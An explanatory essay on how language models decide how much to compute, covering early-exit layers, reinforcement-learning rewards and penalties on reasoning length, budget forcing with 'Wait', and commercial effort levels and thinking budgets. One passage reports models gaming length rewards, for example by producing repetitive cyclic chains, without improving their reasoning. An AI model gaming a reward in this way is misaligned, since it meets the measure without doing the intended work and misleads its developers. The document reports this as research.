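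Ordinary attacks, which aim to cause wrong answers, didn't have this effect. One cut a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 89 to 10 percent while its exit score rose from 0.77 to 0.85, because the network became confident of wrong answers sooner. Together, the attacks show that the stopping point follows the confidence signal even when that signal is unreliable.

### Batches, caches and newer models

Most of these speedups come from handling one input at a time. Teerapittayanon and colleagues note that larger batches reduce the benefit, because every input in a batch has to exit before the next batch can start. Even if 94 percent of digits leave at the first branch, the chance that all 32 digits in a batch do is only about 15 percent. The scheduler that sped up Ouro avoids the wait by replacing finished tokens between loops. This is easier in a looped model, where every loop uses the same weights,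 so tokens at different depths can share one operation. In an ordinary transformer, tokens at layers 5 and 20 need different weights.

The key-value cache at first cancelled Ouro's savings, but it is a smaller obstacle for CALM because the hardware can compute the keys and values for all the skipped layers in parallel.

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models released between 2023 and 2025 can skip, without training any exits for them. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate states and let a token exit once the resulting scores were similar enough to the last layer's. This again requires knowing the last layer's output in advance. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than 5 points.

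| Model | Layers skipped, exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Schuster and colleagues' comparable test on T5 skipped about 80 percent of the decoder layers. In most of the newer models, the intermediate predictions differ from the final one until close to the last layer. Wei and colleagues found the same change within a single model, Pythia, whose middle layers became less like the final output during pretraining. Tuning a small Qwen3 model to follow instructions made its intermediate predictions match the final one even later.

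One exception to the trend is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which skipped the most despite being one of the newest models in the test. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Wei and colleagues otherwise found such models less suited to early exit than models that use all their weights. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so a loss of 5 points is five questions.

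These figures, which Wei and colleagues treat as upper limits, are limits only for this way of exiting. Similarity across the whole vocabulary is a stricter test than agreement on the top token, which was all the T5 experiment required. T5 had also learned to predict from every layer, because its training included a loss for each one. Neither Llama 2 nor the newer models were trained this way, so they can be compared fairly with one another, but comparing them with T5 mixes the effect of a model's age with the effect of its training. Popescu and colleagues found that simple confidence rules worked well in looped models trained with a loss for every loop. Wei and colleagues leave the effect of training newer models for early exit to future work.

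## How reinforcement learning sets the length of reasoning

Most of the newer language models that Wei and colleagues tested need nearly all their layers for every token, so exiting from an earlier layer saves little computation. A reasoning model can instead vary how many tokens it writes before it answers, from fifty on one question to twenty thousand on the next.

### The token that ends the reasoning

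A reasoning model writes its reasoning between two markers. The closing marker is a token, and after producing it the model begins its reply. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the closing marker. The closing marker's probability works like the output of a halting unit, because it is the chance that the model stops reasoning at that point.

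PonderNet has a separate halting unit, whereas a reasoning model ends its reasoning by generating a closing marker, using the same weights that generate every other word. Words well before the marker can determine when it appears. After "Alternatively", for example, the marker is unlikely for at least a few sentences.

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to make Hermes 4, an open reasoning model, close its reasoning after 20,000 tokens. The researchers cut long chains of reasoning at that length, added the closing marker and trained the model to imitate the results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share of answers that ran too long rose from 18.2 to 49.6 percent. The report suggests that imitating long chains taught the model to write more phrases like "Alternatively", which lead to more reasoning. Each chain contained only one closing marker,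 after 20,000 tokens in which the reasoning continued. The researchers then tried training on the marker alone, and chose a limit of 30,000 tokens for the final model.

Reinforcement learning also changes the marker's probability indirectly. Much of the work in this area uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

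$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the group. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers that score above average tend to be long, the closing marker becomes less likely early in a chain. If they tend to be short, it becomes more likely.

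### Growth under a reward for correctness alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. One part of the reward was for a correct answer and the other was for putting the reasoning between markers, and neither depended on length.

This amounts to a penalty of zero per token, so any gain in the chance of a right answer justifies another token. Only the length limit discourages longer answers, because an answer cut off by the limit earns nothing for correctness. DeepSeek set the limit at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 for the remaining 2,200.

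R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length, length and accuracy both jumped. So on at least some questions, the old limit had stopped the model when more reasoning would still have helped.

When the reward has no length penalty, a chain of thought that continues after reaching the right answer earns the same reward as one that stops there. The growth in length during training must therefore come either from longer answers being right more often or from something else in the training procedure.

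Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that GRPO's loss favours shorter answers among right ones and longer answers among wrong ones. The loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in answer $i$ gets a push proportional to the advantage $A_i$ divided by the answer's length. If two wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of the short one by 0.002 and each token of the long one by only 0.0002. When the answers are right, the push is upwards, and it is again larger for each token of the short one. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) infers that training on right answers alone should shorten a model's output, and training on wrong ones alone should lengthen it.

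To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights in two ways, with the ordinary loss and with a corrected loss that removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Under the ordinary loss, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under the corrected loss, length still grew with the reward but did not keep growing after the reward levelled off, and wrong answers on the test questions were much shorter. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of another common algorithm.

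How much of R1-Zero's own growth came from this is unknown. Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length.

Rewarding correctness doesn't always make a model's answers longer. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) trained two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With no penalty on length, the models' answers to competition problems became shorter. Arora and Zanette suspect this happened because the models had not been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training questions were too easy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports a sharp drop in answer length early in training for models that already followed instructions.

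*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports the most extreme case. On questions of judgement, a model that guessed the label directly improved faster than one that reasoned first, and after about 70 training steps the reasoning shrank towards nothing. Outcome rewards seem to move reasoning towards the lengths that produce right answers, which in mathematics usually means longer chains.

### What a price per token does

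The simplest way to discourage long reasoning is to subtract a fixed penalty $c$ from the reward for each token. If $a(n)$ is the probability of a correct answer after $n$ tokens of reasoning, the expected reward is $a(n) - cn$, and the best stopping point is where one more token raises $a(n)$ by exactly $c$.

The table below uses three invented questions. On the easiest, the model starts with a 50 percent chance of being right and improves quickly. On the other two, it starts with no chance of being right and improves more slowly. The table gives the best stopping point under two penalties on length, and the length that an aspiration level of 95 percent would require.

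| Chance of a right answer after $n$ tokens | Price 0.00005 | Price 0.0001 | Aspiration level 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-0.5\,e^{-n/1000}$ | 2,300 tokens, 95% right | 1,600 tokens, 90% right | 2,300 tokens |
| $1-e^{-n/5000}$ | 6,900 tokens, 75% right | 3,500 tokens, 50% right | 15,000 tokens |
| $1-e^{-n/25000}$ | 0 tokens, 0% right | 0 tokens, 0% right | 75,000 tokens |

For curves of this shape, the chance of error at the best stopping point equals the penalty per token times the number in the exponent. At the lower penalty, that is 0.00005 × 1,000, or 5 percent, on the first question and 0.00005 × 5,000, or 25 percent, on the second. Applying the same penalty to every question therefore makes the best policy less accurate on harder ones. On the third question, the first token adds only 0.00004, which is less than the penalty, so the best policy is to give up at once.

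The example assumes that the model can't tell when it has found the answer. Suppose instead that it always recognizes a right answer, and that on the second question each token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing one. Until the model finds the answer, the next token is worth 0.0002, four times the lower per-token penalty. The best policy is then to reason until the answer turns up, however long that takes, and then stop, which is also what a model with an aspiration level would do. The two rules still differ on the third question, where a model following the marginal-value rule would stop at once and one with an aspiration level would keep searching.

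### Who pays, and when

Researchers have tried several versions of this reward, which differ in whether they penalize wrong answers for their length and in what counts as long. In the table, $n$ is the length of an answer, $N$ is a length given in the prompt, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are numbers that the designer sets.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best length when no answer will be right |
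|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | $1$ | $0$ | any |
| Price on every answer | $1-cn$ | $-cn$ | as short as possible |
| Price on right answers | $1-cn$ | $0$ | any |
| Relative to other right answers | $1-\alpha\,\sigma\big((n-\text{mean})/\text{std}\big)$ | $0$ | any |
| Exact target | $1-\alpha\lvert N-n\rvert$ | $-\alpha\lvert N-n\rvert$ | $N$ |
| Maximum length | $\alpha(N-n)+0.5$, kept between 0 and 1 | $0$ | any |

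Only a length penalty on every answer, including wrong ones, gives a model a reason to give up on a question it can't solve. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a common approach and criticizes it for penalizing useful and useless tokens alike.

A penalty on length can sharply reduce accuracy as well as length. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights using a penalty of 0.005 per token, so that 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a right answer. In 50 steps, average length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent.

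The shorter reasoning raised the reward, measured as accuracy minus a penalty for tokens, from 0.15 to 0.21. On MultiArith, an easier set, accuracy fell from 97.8 to 83.9 percent and the reward fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, so the model shortened its reasoning more than even this penalty justified. It cut its reasoning to around 40 percent of the former length on all four test sets, which looks more like a general shortening than an adjustment to each question.

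Penalizing length only when the answer is right changes little on questions the model can usually solve. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the best stopping points on the first two invented questions move to about 2,200 and 6,500 tokens. On the third, however, the model should now reason for about 9,100 tokens and be right 30 percent of the time, because wrong answers receive no length penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives this form of the reward and reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers accuracy.

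### Penalties relative to other right answers

Arora and Zanette reduce the reward for a correct answer according to how its length compares with that of the model's other correct answers to the same question. The penalty is $\alpha$ multiplied by a sigmoid $\sigma$ of the relative length, so it is $\alpha/2$ for an answer of average length and nearly $\alpha$ for a very long one.

Near the average length, each extra token adds $\alpha/(4\,\text{std})$ to the penalty, where std is the standard deviation of the lengths. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.00005 when the standard deviation is 500 tokens, and 0.00001 on a harder question where the lengths of right answers have a standard deviation of 2,500 tokens. For the first two invented questions, these penalties put the best stopping points at about 2,300 and 15,000 tokens, with 95 percent accuracy on both. Because the penalty per token falls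 as questions get harder, a relative penalty can come close to holding every question to the same quality, as an aspiration level does.

The setting $\alpha$ also limits how much accuracy can be traded for shorter reasoning. At $\alpha = 0.1$, shorter reasoning can't score better if it loses more than a tenth of the right answers. But the answers used for comparison change during training. Once they are all short and similar in length, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the same $\alpha$ implies a penalty of 0.00025 per token, five times the original.

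Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealized setting where the model can learn to answer every question correctly. In practice, it reduced accuracy slightly when they trained distilled DeepSeek models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights for 100 steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model's answers to MATH problems shrank from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1 point. At $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy fell more, which they attribute to length falling faster than the model could adapt.

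Reinforcement learning itself caused some of the shortening, since answers got shorter even with $\alpha$ at zero. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22 percent fewer on AIME than the one trained with $\alpha = 0$. It kept most of its reasoning on the harder problems, as it should under either stopping rule.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025, used a similar penalty. According to *ShorterBetter* (2025), that penalty compares each answer's length with that of the shortest answer in its group. *ShorterBetter*'s own method uses the length of the shortest correct answer as its target. This target doesn't account for the price of computation, and it can reward luck, because the shortest correct answer may have been a guess.

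### How normalization changes the price

The length penalty that training applies often differs from the one written into the reward. GRPO, for example, divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the penalty is 0.00005 per token, and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only by length, so their standard deviation is 0.025 and each extra token lowers the advantage by 0.002. If half the answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and each extra token lowers the advantage by only 0.0001. The effective penalty is therefore about twenty times as strong on a question the model always solves as on one it solves half the time.

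Lowering the length penalty doesn't help when all the answers in a group are right, because the standard deviation of the rewards falls in proportion. Arora and Zanette show that, with their own penalty, if the rewards in such a group are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of $\sqrt 3$ whatever $\alpha$ is. They therefore chose not to divide by the standard deviation. When they restored the division as a test, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

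### Lengths set in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose how long the model reasons. During training, they added a sentence to each question asking the model to think for $N$ tokens, with $N$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and rewarded the model for answering correctly and for hitting the target length.

With $\alpha = 0.0003$, each token above or below the target reduces the reward by 0.0003. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model has a right answer after 600, stopping there would reduce the reward by 0.9. The model gets more reward by filling the remaining 3,000 tokens, whether or not they are useful. This reward implements neither stopping rule, since the stopping point depends on the user's target and hardly on the state of the answer.

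The version with a maximum length gives a correct answer more reward the shorter it is, up to a cap. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the length limit and the full reward once it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 700 steps on exact length targets, then for another 120 on maximum lengths. On mathematics, the average length came within about 3 percent of the target, though answers that are too long and too short cancel out in this figure. On other subjects the gap was 20 to 40 percent. The exact version was about 1 point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets. The maximum version was as accurate as the model without targets, and it often used fewer tokens than the exact version, as few as half, because it could stop early on easier problems.

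Training on many lengths also improved short reasoning. Using about 720 tokens per problem, the maximum version solved 46.2 percent of problems across four mathematics sets, while an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size solved 41.0 percent with slightly more tokens.

At least one commercial model was trained with this technique. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps on the exact reward, followed by about 100 on the maximum reward, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

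### Whether to reason at all

A model can also halt before it reasons at all. AdaptThink, Thinkless and AdaCtrl train a model to choose between answering at once and reasoning first. The marginal-value rule and an aspiration level can lead to different choices here. Suppose a model is right 92 percent of the time if it answers immediately and 97 percent after 1,500 tokens of reasoning. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, reasoning raises expected accuracy by 0.05 but incurs a penalty of 0.075, so under the marginal-value rule the model answers at once. With an aspiration level of 95 percent, it has to reason first because the immediate answer is not accurate enough.

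*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected the accuracy of Qwen3 models mainly on questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. A model that followed the marginal-value rule would therefore reason longest on moderately difficult questions and briefly on hopeless ones, while one with an aspiration level would reason longest on the hopeless ones.

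The method of De Sabbata and colleagues covers both decisions because it rewards a chain of reasoning only for how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer compared with answering without reasoning. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on 4,096 questions about science, everyday knowledge, arithmetic and logic. The table compares their method with STaR, which selects chains only for correctness.

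| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3B | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

Only the savings in tokens, not the differences in accuracy, exceed the margins of error. De Sabbata and colleagues separated questions that the untrained model could answer directly from those it couldn't. All the methods used fewer tokens on the easy questions, and the difference was largest with their reward, up to 50 percent on the smaller model.

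The penalty was 0.1 per token, which is very high. A chain of 150 tokens reduces the reward by 15, and it can make up for that only if the model would otherwise give the right answer a probability below one in three million. On almost every question, a far shorter chain or none would earn the highest reward. The trained models still wrote about 150 tokens. Training consisted of five rounds of imitating the better sampled chains, with each round starting again from the original model, and this can change length only so much.

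### Collapse

Training under a length penalty sometimes produces a model that barely reasons. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards that gave short correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3. Some versions also included a small length term for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and average length.

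| Training step | Bonus only, first run | Bonus only, second run | Wrong-answer term, weight 0.01 | Wrong-answer term, weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

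Training lowered the model's average reward in the second run, so a length penalty doesn't explain the collapse. A right answer received a reward between 1 and 1.3, so the original model averaged at least 0.888 on these problems, while the collapsed model, with 59.6 percent right, averaged at most 0.775. The Llama model trained with a penalty of 0.005 per token also lost accuracy, but its reward on GSM8K went up.

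Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the term applied to wrong answers. They argue that it constantly pushes the model towards short answers, and that the push becomes much stronger when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences in length. All their runs with a continuous term of this kind collapsed. However, their explanation requires the term to penalise long wrong answers more than short ones, and their printed formula does the opposite. They also ran each weight only once, and one of the two runs without the term collapsed too. The evidence better supports this division as the cause, since every run used it and Arora and Zanette saw a similar drop when they restored it.

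*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found a milder form of the problem. Early in training, shorter answers were more often right, so cutting length did not reduce accuracy. That link weakened as training continued, but the penalty still favored shorter answers. With a stronger penalty, the model lost more accuracy for the same saving in tokens. A stronger penalty should only move a model to a different point on its trade-off curve between accuracy and length, so it must also have damaged the reasoning.

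Models can also satisfy a length reward without changing their reasoning in the intended way. In *To Think or Not to Think*, rewarding long answers eventually produced chains that repeated in cycles, and rewarding short ones sometimes made answers longer. In the visual reasoning experiments, a length bonus likewise made answers much longer, while accuracy hardly changed.

### Prices that adapt

Several methods from 2026 replace the fixed length penalty with one that depends on the question or on the progress of training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes length only in a zone just below the maximum, so its penalty is mostly a softened cap. It multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solved the question. With $\gamma = 1$, a question that the model solves 90 percent of the time carries three times the penalty of one it solves 30 percent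 of the time. Answers that reach the maximum always receive the full penalty, because otherwise the model could learn to reason up to the maximum on hard questions.

Other methods try to penalize only wasted reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing* compares each right answer with an efficient one from the same group and penalizes only the tokens beyond the efficient answer's length where the model was very uncertain what to write next. *Know When to Stop* (2026) looks for stretches of reasoning in which the answer drifts, instead of counting tokens. If this signal is reliable, it comes closer to the marginal-value rule than a fixed penalty per token does, because it depends on how a stretch of reasoning affected the answer.

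Lee and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the size of the brevity bonus during training, weakening it whenever accuracy drops. Only correct answers earn the bonus, and their length is measured against a running average of recent correct answers. On the MATH problems, this method cut tokens by 62 percent and kept accuracy close to the original model's. The designer effectively sets an aspiration level for the model's average accuracy, and the bonus adjusts to maintain it. On any single question, however, the reward still favours stopping when more reasoning would add less reward than it would lose in bonus.

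## Thinking budgets and budget forcing

A reasoning model learns during training when to stop, but whoever runs the model can override this. They can edit the text while the model is generating it, cut the output off at a fixed length, or ask in the prompt for more or less reasoning. Researchers mostly edit the text, to see how accuracy depends on length. Companies that sell access to models offer cut-offs and settings that guide how much the model reasons.

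### Ending the reasoning, or not letting it end

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called their method budget forcing. To enforce a maximum, their program inserts the closing marker once the reasoning reaches the limit, and the model then gives its current best answer. To enforce a minimum, the program blocks the closing marker and writes "Wait" instead, and the model continues as if it had generated that word itself. In one example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry" and is about to answer. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

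"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a model made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. The Qwen model was trained to imitate reasoning that Google's Gemini wrote for 1,000 hard, varied and cleanly written questions, chosen from 59,029. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. It included no reward or penalty for length, so s1-32B learned when to stop only by imitating Gemini. By the paper's own grading, only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 examples reach the right answer. In the rest, the marker that ends the reasoning comes after a wrong answer, so s1-32B could easily have learned to stop too soon.

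The table shows accuracy when the program blocked the closing marker twice and inserted various words. The three sets have 30, 500 and 198 questions.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker blocked, nothing inserted | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

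Appending "Wait" more times raised accuracy on AIME to 56.7 percent, but accuracy levelled off at six "Wait"s. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The improvements are small in absolute terms. The model went from solving 15 AIME problems to 17, and appending "Wait" twice gained it four questions on GPQA. The two extra AIME problems could easily be luck, since Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval from −13 to +20 points for a different comparison on the same 30 problems, where the measured difference was 3.3 points.

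Some of the benefit also came from stopping the model at about 30,000 tokens, which let it make a best guess when it was stuck in a loop. The cap accounts for the whole rise on MATH, from 92.6 to 93.0 percent, and for one of the three points gained on GPQA.

### Why a cap always produces a rising curve

Muennighoff and colleagues also plotted accuracy against reasoning length and found a steep rise. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the rise in such experiments to the maximum limit on reasoning length.

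Suppose a model finishes half its problems in 2,000 tokens and the other half in 6,000, gets 80 percent of each half right, and can't answer a problem if it is cut off. It scores 0 with a cap of 1,000 tokens, 40 percent with a cap of 3,000, and 80 percent with a cap of 7,000. The score rises only because the model finishes more problems, so the increase isn't evidence that thinking longer improves its answers. Raising the cap to 20,000 would leave the score at 80 percent.

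Testing whether more reasoning would help requires making the model continue past the point where it stops by itself. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* found that doing this by appending "Wait" gave inconsistent results, because the model may switch back and forth between solutions. The paper contrasts this with models like DeepSeek-R1, where reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning and also raised the accuracy the model could reach.

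*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls budget forcing a minimal way to allocate computation adaptively. That seems generous to me, because the program applies the same cap, or the same number of "Wait"s, to every question. Any adaptation comes from when the model stops on its own.

### What repeated checking does to accuracy

A simple calculation shows why "Wait" might help on one set of questions, do nothing on another and do harm on a third. Suppose each "Wait" turns a share $a$ of the right answers wrong and a share $b$ of the wrong answers right. If $p_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ of them, then

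$$p_{k+1} = (1-a)\,p_k + b\,(1-p_k),$$

and accuracy moves towards $b/(a+b)$ wherever it started. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, the limit is 67 percent.

| Accuracy when the model stops by itself | After 2 "Wait"s | After 6 "Wait"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 76% | 72% |

So the same intervention can appear to improve a model on hard questions and damage it on easy ones. Real rates would differ between questions, since a model presumably abandons a right answer less often when the question is easy. Accuracy levels off even though individual answers keep changing, which fits the switching between solutions. The unchanged 93.0 percent on MATH could mean that adding "Wait" changed no answers, or that it corrected as many as it made wrong.

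The result of this calculation depends on whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones when it rechecks them. If it never abandoned a right answer, $a$ would be zero and more checking could only help.

### Telling the model how long to think

A user can also state a limit in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They measured control as the share of test runs in which the reasoning stayed within the limit.

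| Method | Runs within the limit | Best accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Maximum number of tokens in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| The same, with budget forcing added | 100% | 40.0% |
| Maximum number of steps in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 36.7% |

These shares come from at most five runs per method, so 40 percent means two of five. The paper still concludes that the model can't reliably count tokens, even after being trained to.

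The limit on steps failed in a different way. Each step was supposed to be about 100 tokens, but the model wrote shorter steps when it was given more of them, so the total length hardly changed. With a limit of 512 steps, the response exceeded the model's context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Reinforcement learning on length targets works better, as Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 showed, at least in mathematics.

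### Cut-offs and signals in commercial models

The large developers now offer both kinds of control, and their documentation from late 2026 is fairly clear about which is which.

| Control | Where it exists | Enforced? | What ends the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on output tokens | GPT and Claude models | yes | the model, or the cap if the output reaches it |
| Thinking budget in tokens | Gemini 2.5, older Claude models | no | the model, guided by a number |
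| Effort or thinking level | GPT, Claude and Gemini 3 models | no | the model, guided by a level |
| Task budget | some Claude models | no | the model, guided by a countdown |

The output cap is cruder than budget forcing, because it stops generation without first inserting a closing marker to prompt an answer. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the cap before it contains any visible text, so the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Claude models have the same kind of cap, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* points out that a cap sized for a response without thinking is often too small when the model thinks.

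A thinking budget does not strictly limit how many tokens a model uses to think. Google lets users of Gemini 2.5 Pro set a budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens, but notes that the model may go over or under it. A setting of −1 leaves the amount to the model. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes its budget, which has a minimum of 1,024 tokens, as a target rather than a strict cap, and adds that the model may stop well before reaching it.

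Both companies have been moving away from these numbers. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject a thinking budget, and Google recommends levels instead of budgets for Gemini 3. When Google introduced the levels, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) described them as a control on the maximum depth of thinking. According to Google's current documentation, even the "minimal" level doesn't guarantee that the model won't think.

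The level is now the main control at all three companies. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model has all of them. Claude's levels run from "low" to "max", and Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than at a higher one. The setting also affects how many tools the model uses. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* describes the setting as shifting a baseline, with the model still adjusting how much work it does to suit the problem.

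The amount of thinking at a given effort level varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 think different amounts at the same level, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Effort* reports that Opus 4.7 keeps to the lower levels more strictly than Opus 4.6. Results "at high effort" are therefore hard to compare between models, or even between versions of one model.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens, visible only to the model, for long tasks with many tool calls. The countdown covers thinking, tool use and output, and the model may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be awkward to interrupt. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. This fits a marginal-value rule, under which a model gives up early when the available tokens are too few to produce a useful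 result. Under a pure aspiration-level rule, it would have kept trying until the budget ran out. But the developer may also have trained the model directly to respond this way to small budgets.

### What the higher settings buy

Developers promise little from the highest levels. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by "high", that gains above it are uneven, and that "max" often adds only a little over the level below. OpenAI advises using "xhigh" only when a customer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and money, which leaves the customer to apply the marginal-value rule.

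To apply it, the customer needs the cost of each *additional* right answer. The figures below are invented.

| Level | Accuracy | Cost per task | Cost per right answer | Cost per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | $0.10 | $0.17 | – |
| Medium | 70% | $0.25 | $0.36 | $1.50 |
| High | 75% | $0.60 | $0.80 | $7.00 |
| Max | 76% | $2.00 | $2.63 | $140.00 |

At the top level, "max", a right answer costs $2.63 on average. Going from "high" to "max" adds $1.40 to every task and produces one more right answer per hundred tasks, so each extra right answer costs $140.

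### A lower price or a higher standard

Effort levels come close to the test proposed in the first section, which changes the penalty on computation while keeping the weights fixed. According to Anthropic, the effort level goes into the prompt, so the same weights produce shorter or longer reasoning depending on the level.

An effort level of "high" could mean either a lower penalty on each token or a higher standard for the answer, and Anthropic's documentation supports either reading. It describes "high" as using as many tokens as the task needs for excellent results, which sounds like an aspiration level. It describes "max" as pursuing capability without regard to the cost of tokens, which is a penalty of zero. It describes the choice to think at all as depending on whether reasoning would improve the answer, which is a marginal-value comparison. These descriptions were written to help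 customers and aren't evidence about what happens inside the model.

The readings predict different behaviour. The table shows how the best stopping point moves if a higher effort level halves the price per token, and how it moves if the level raises the required accuracy. It uses the three invented questions from the previous section, where the chance of a right answer rises quickly, slowly or very slowly with the length of the reasoning.

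| Question | Price falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005 | Required accuracy rises from 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1,600 to 2,300 tokens | 1,600 to 2,300 tokens |
| Slow | 3,500 to 6,900 tokens | 11,500 to 15,000 tokens |
| Very slow | 0 to 0 tokens | 58,000 to 75,000 tokens |

Suppose one model stops when further thinking would help too little, and another stops only when its answer meets a set standard. On a quick question, the two behave the same way. On a very slow one, the first gives up at both effort settings, and the second works for a very long time at both. Anthropic has said that Claude still thinks about hard problems at low effort, but this doesn't show which rule Claude follows, because either rule would lead to a good deal of thinking on a moderately slow question. Finding out would require testing nearly hopeless questions at every effort level.

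### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

If extra reasoning were at worst useless, an overly generous budget would only waste tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks where it does harm. Its suite has five main tasks, built to find the conditions that cause a decline, and 15 more related to safety. A decline counted only if accuracy changed by more than 2 percent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. (For tasks where the model predicts a number, the requirement was a change of more than 0.05 in the typical size of the error.)

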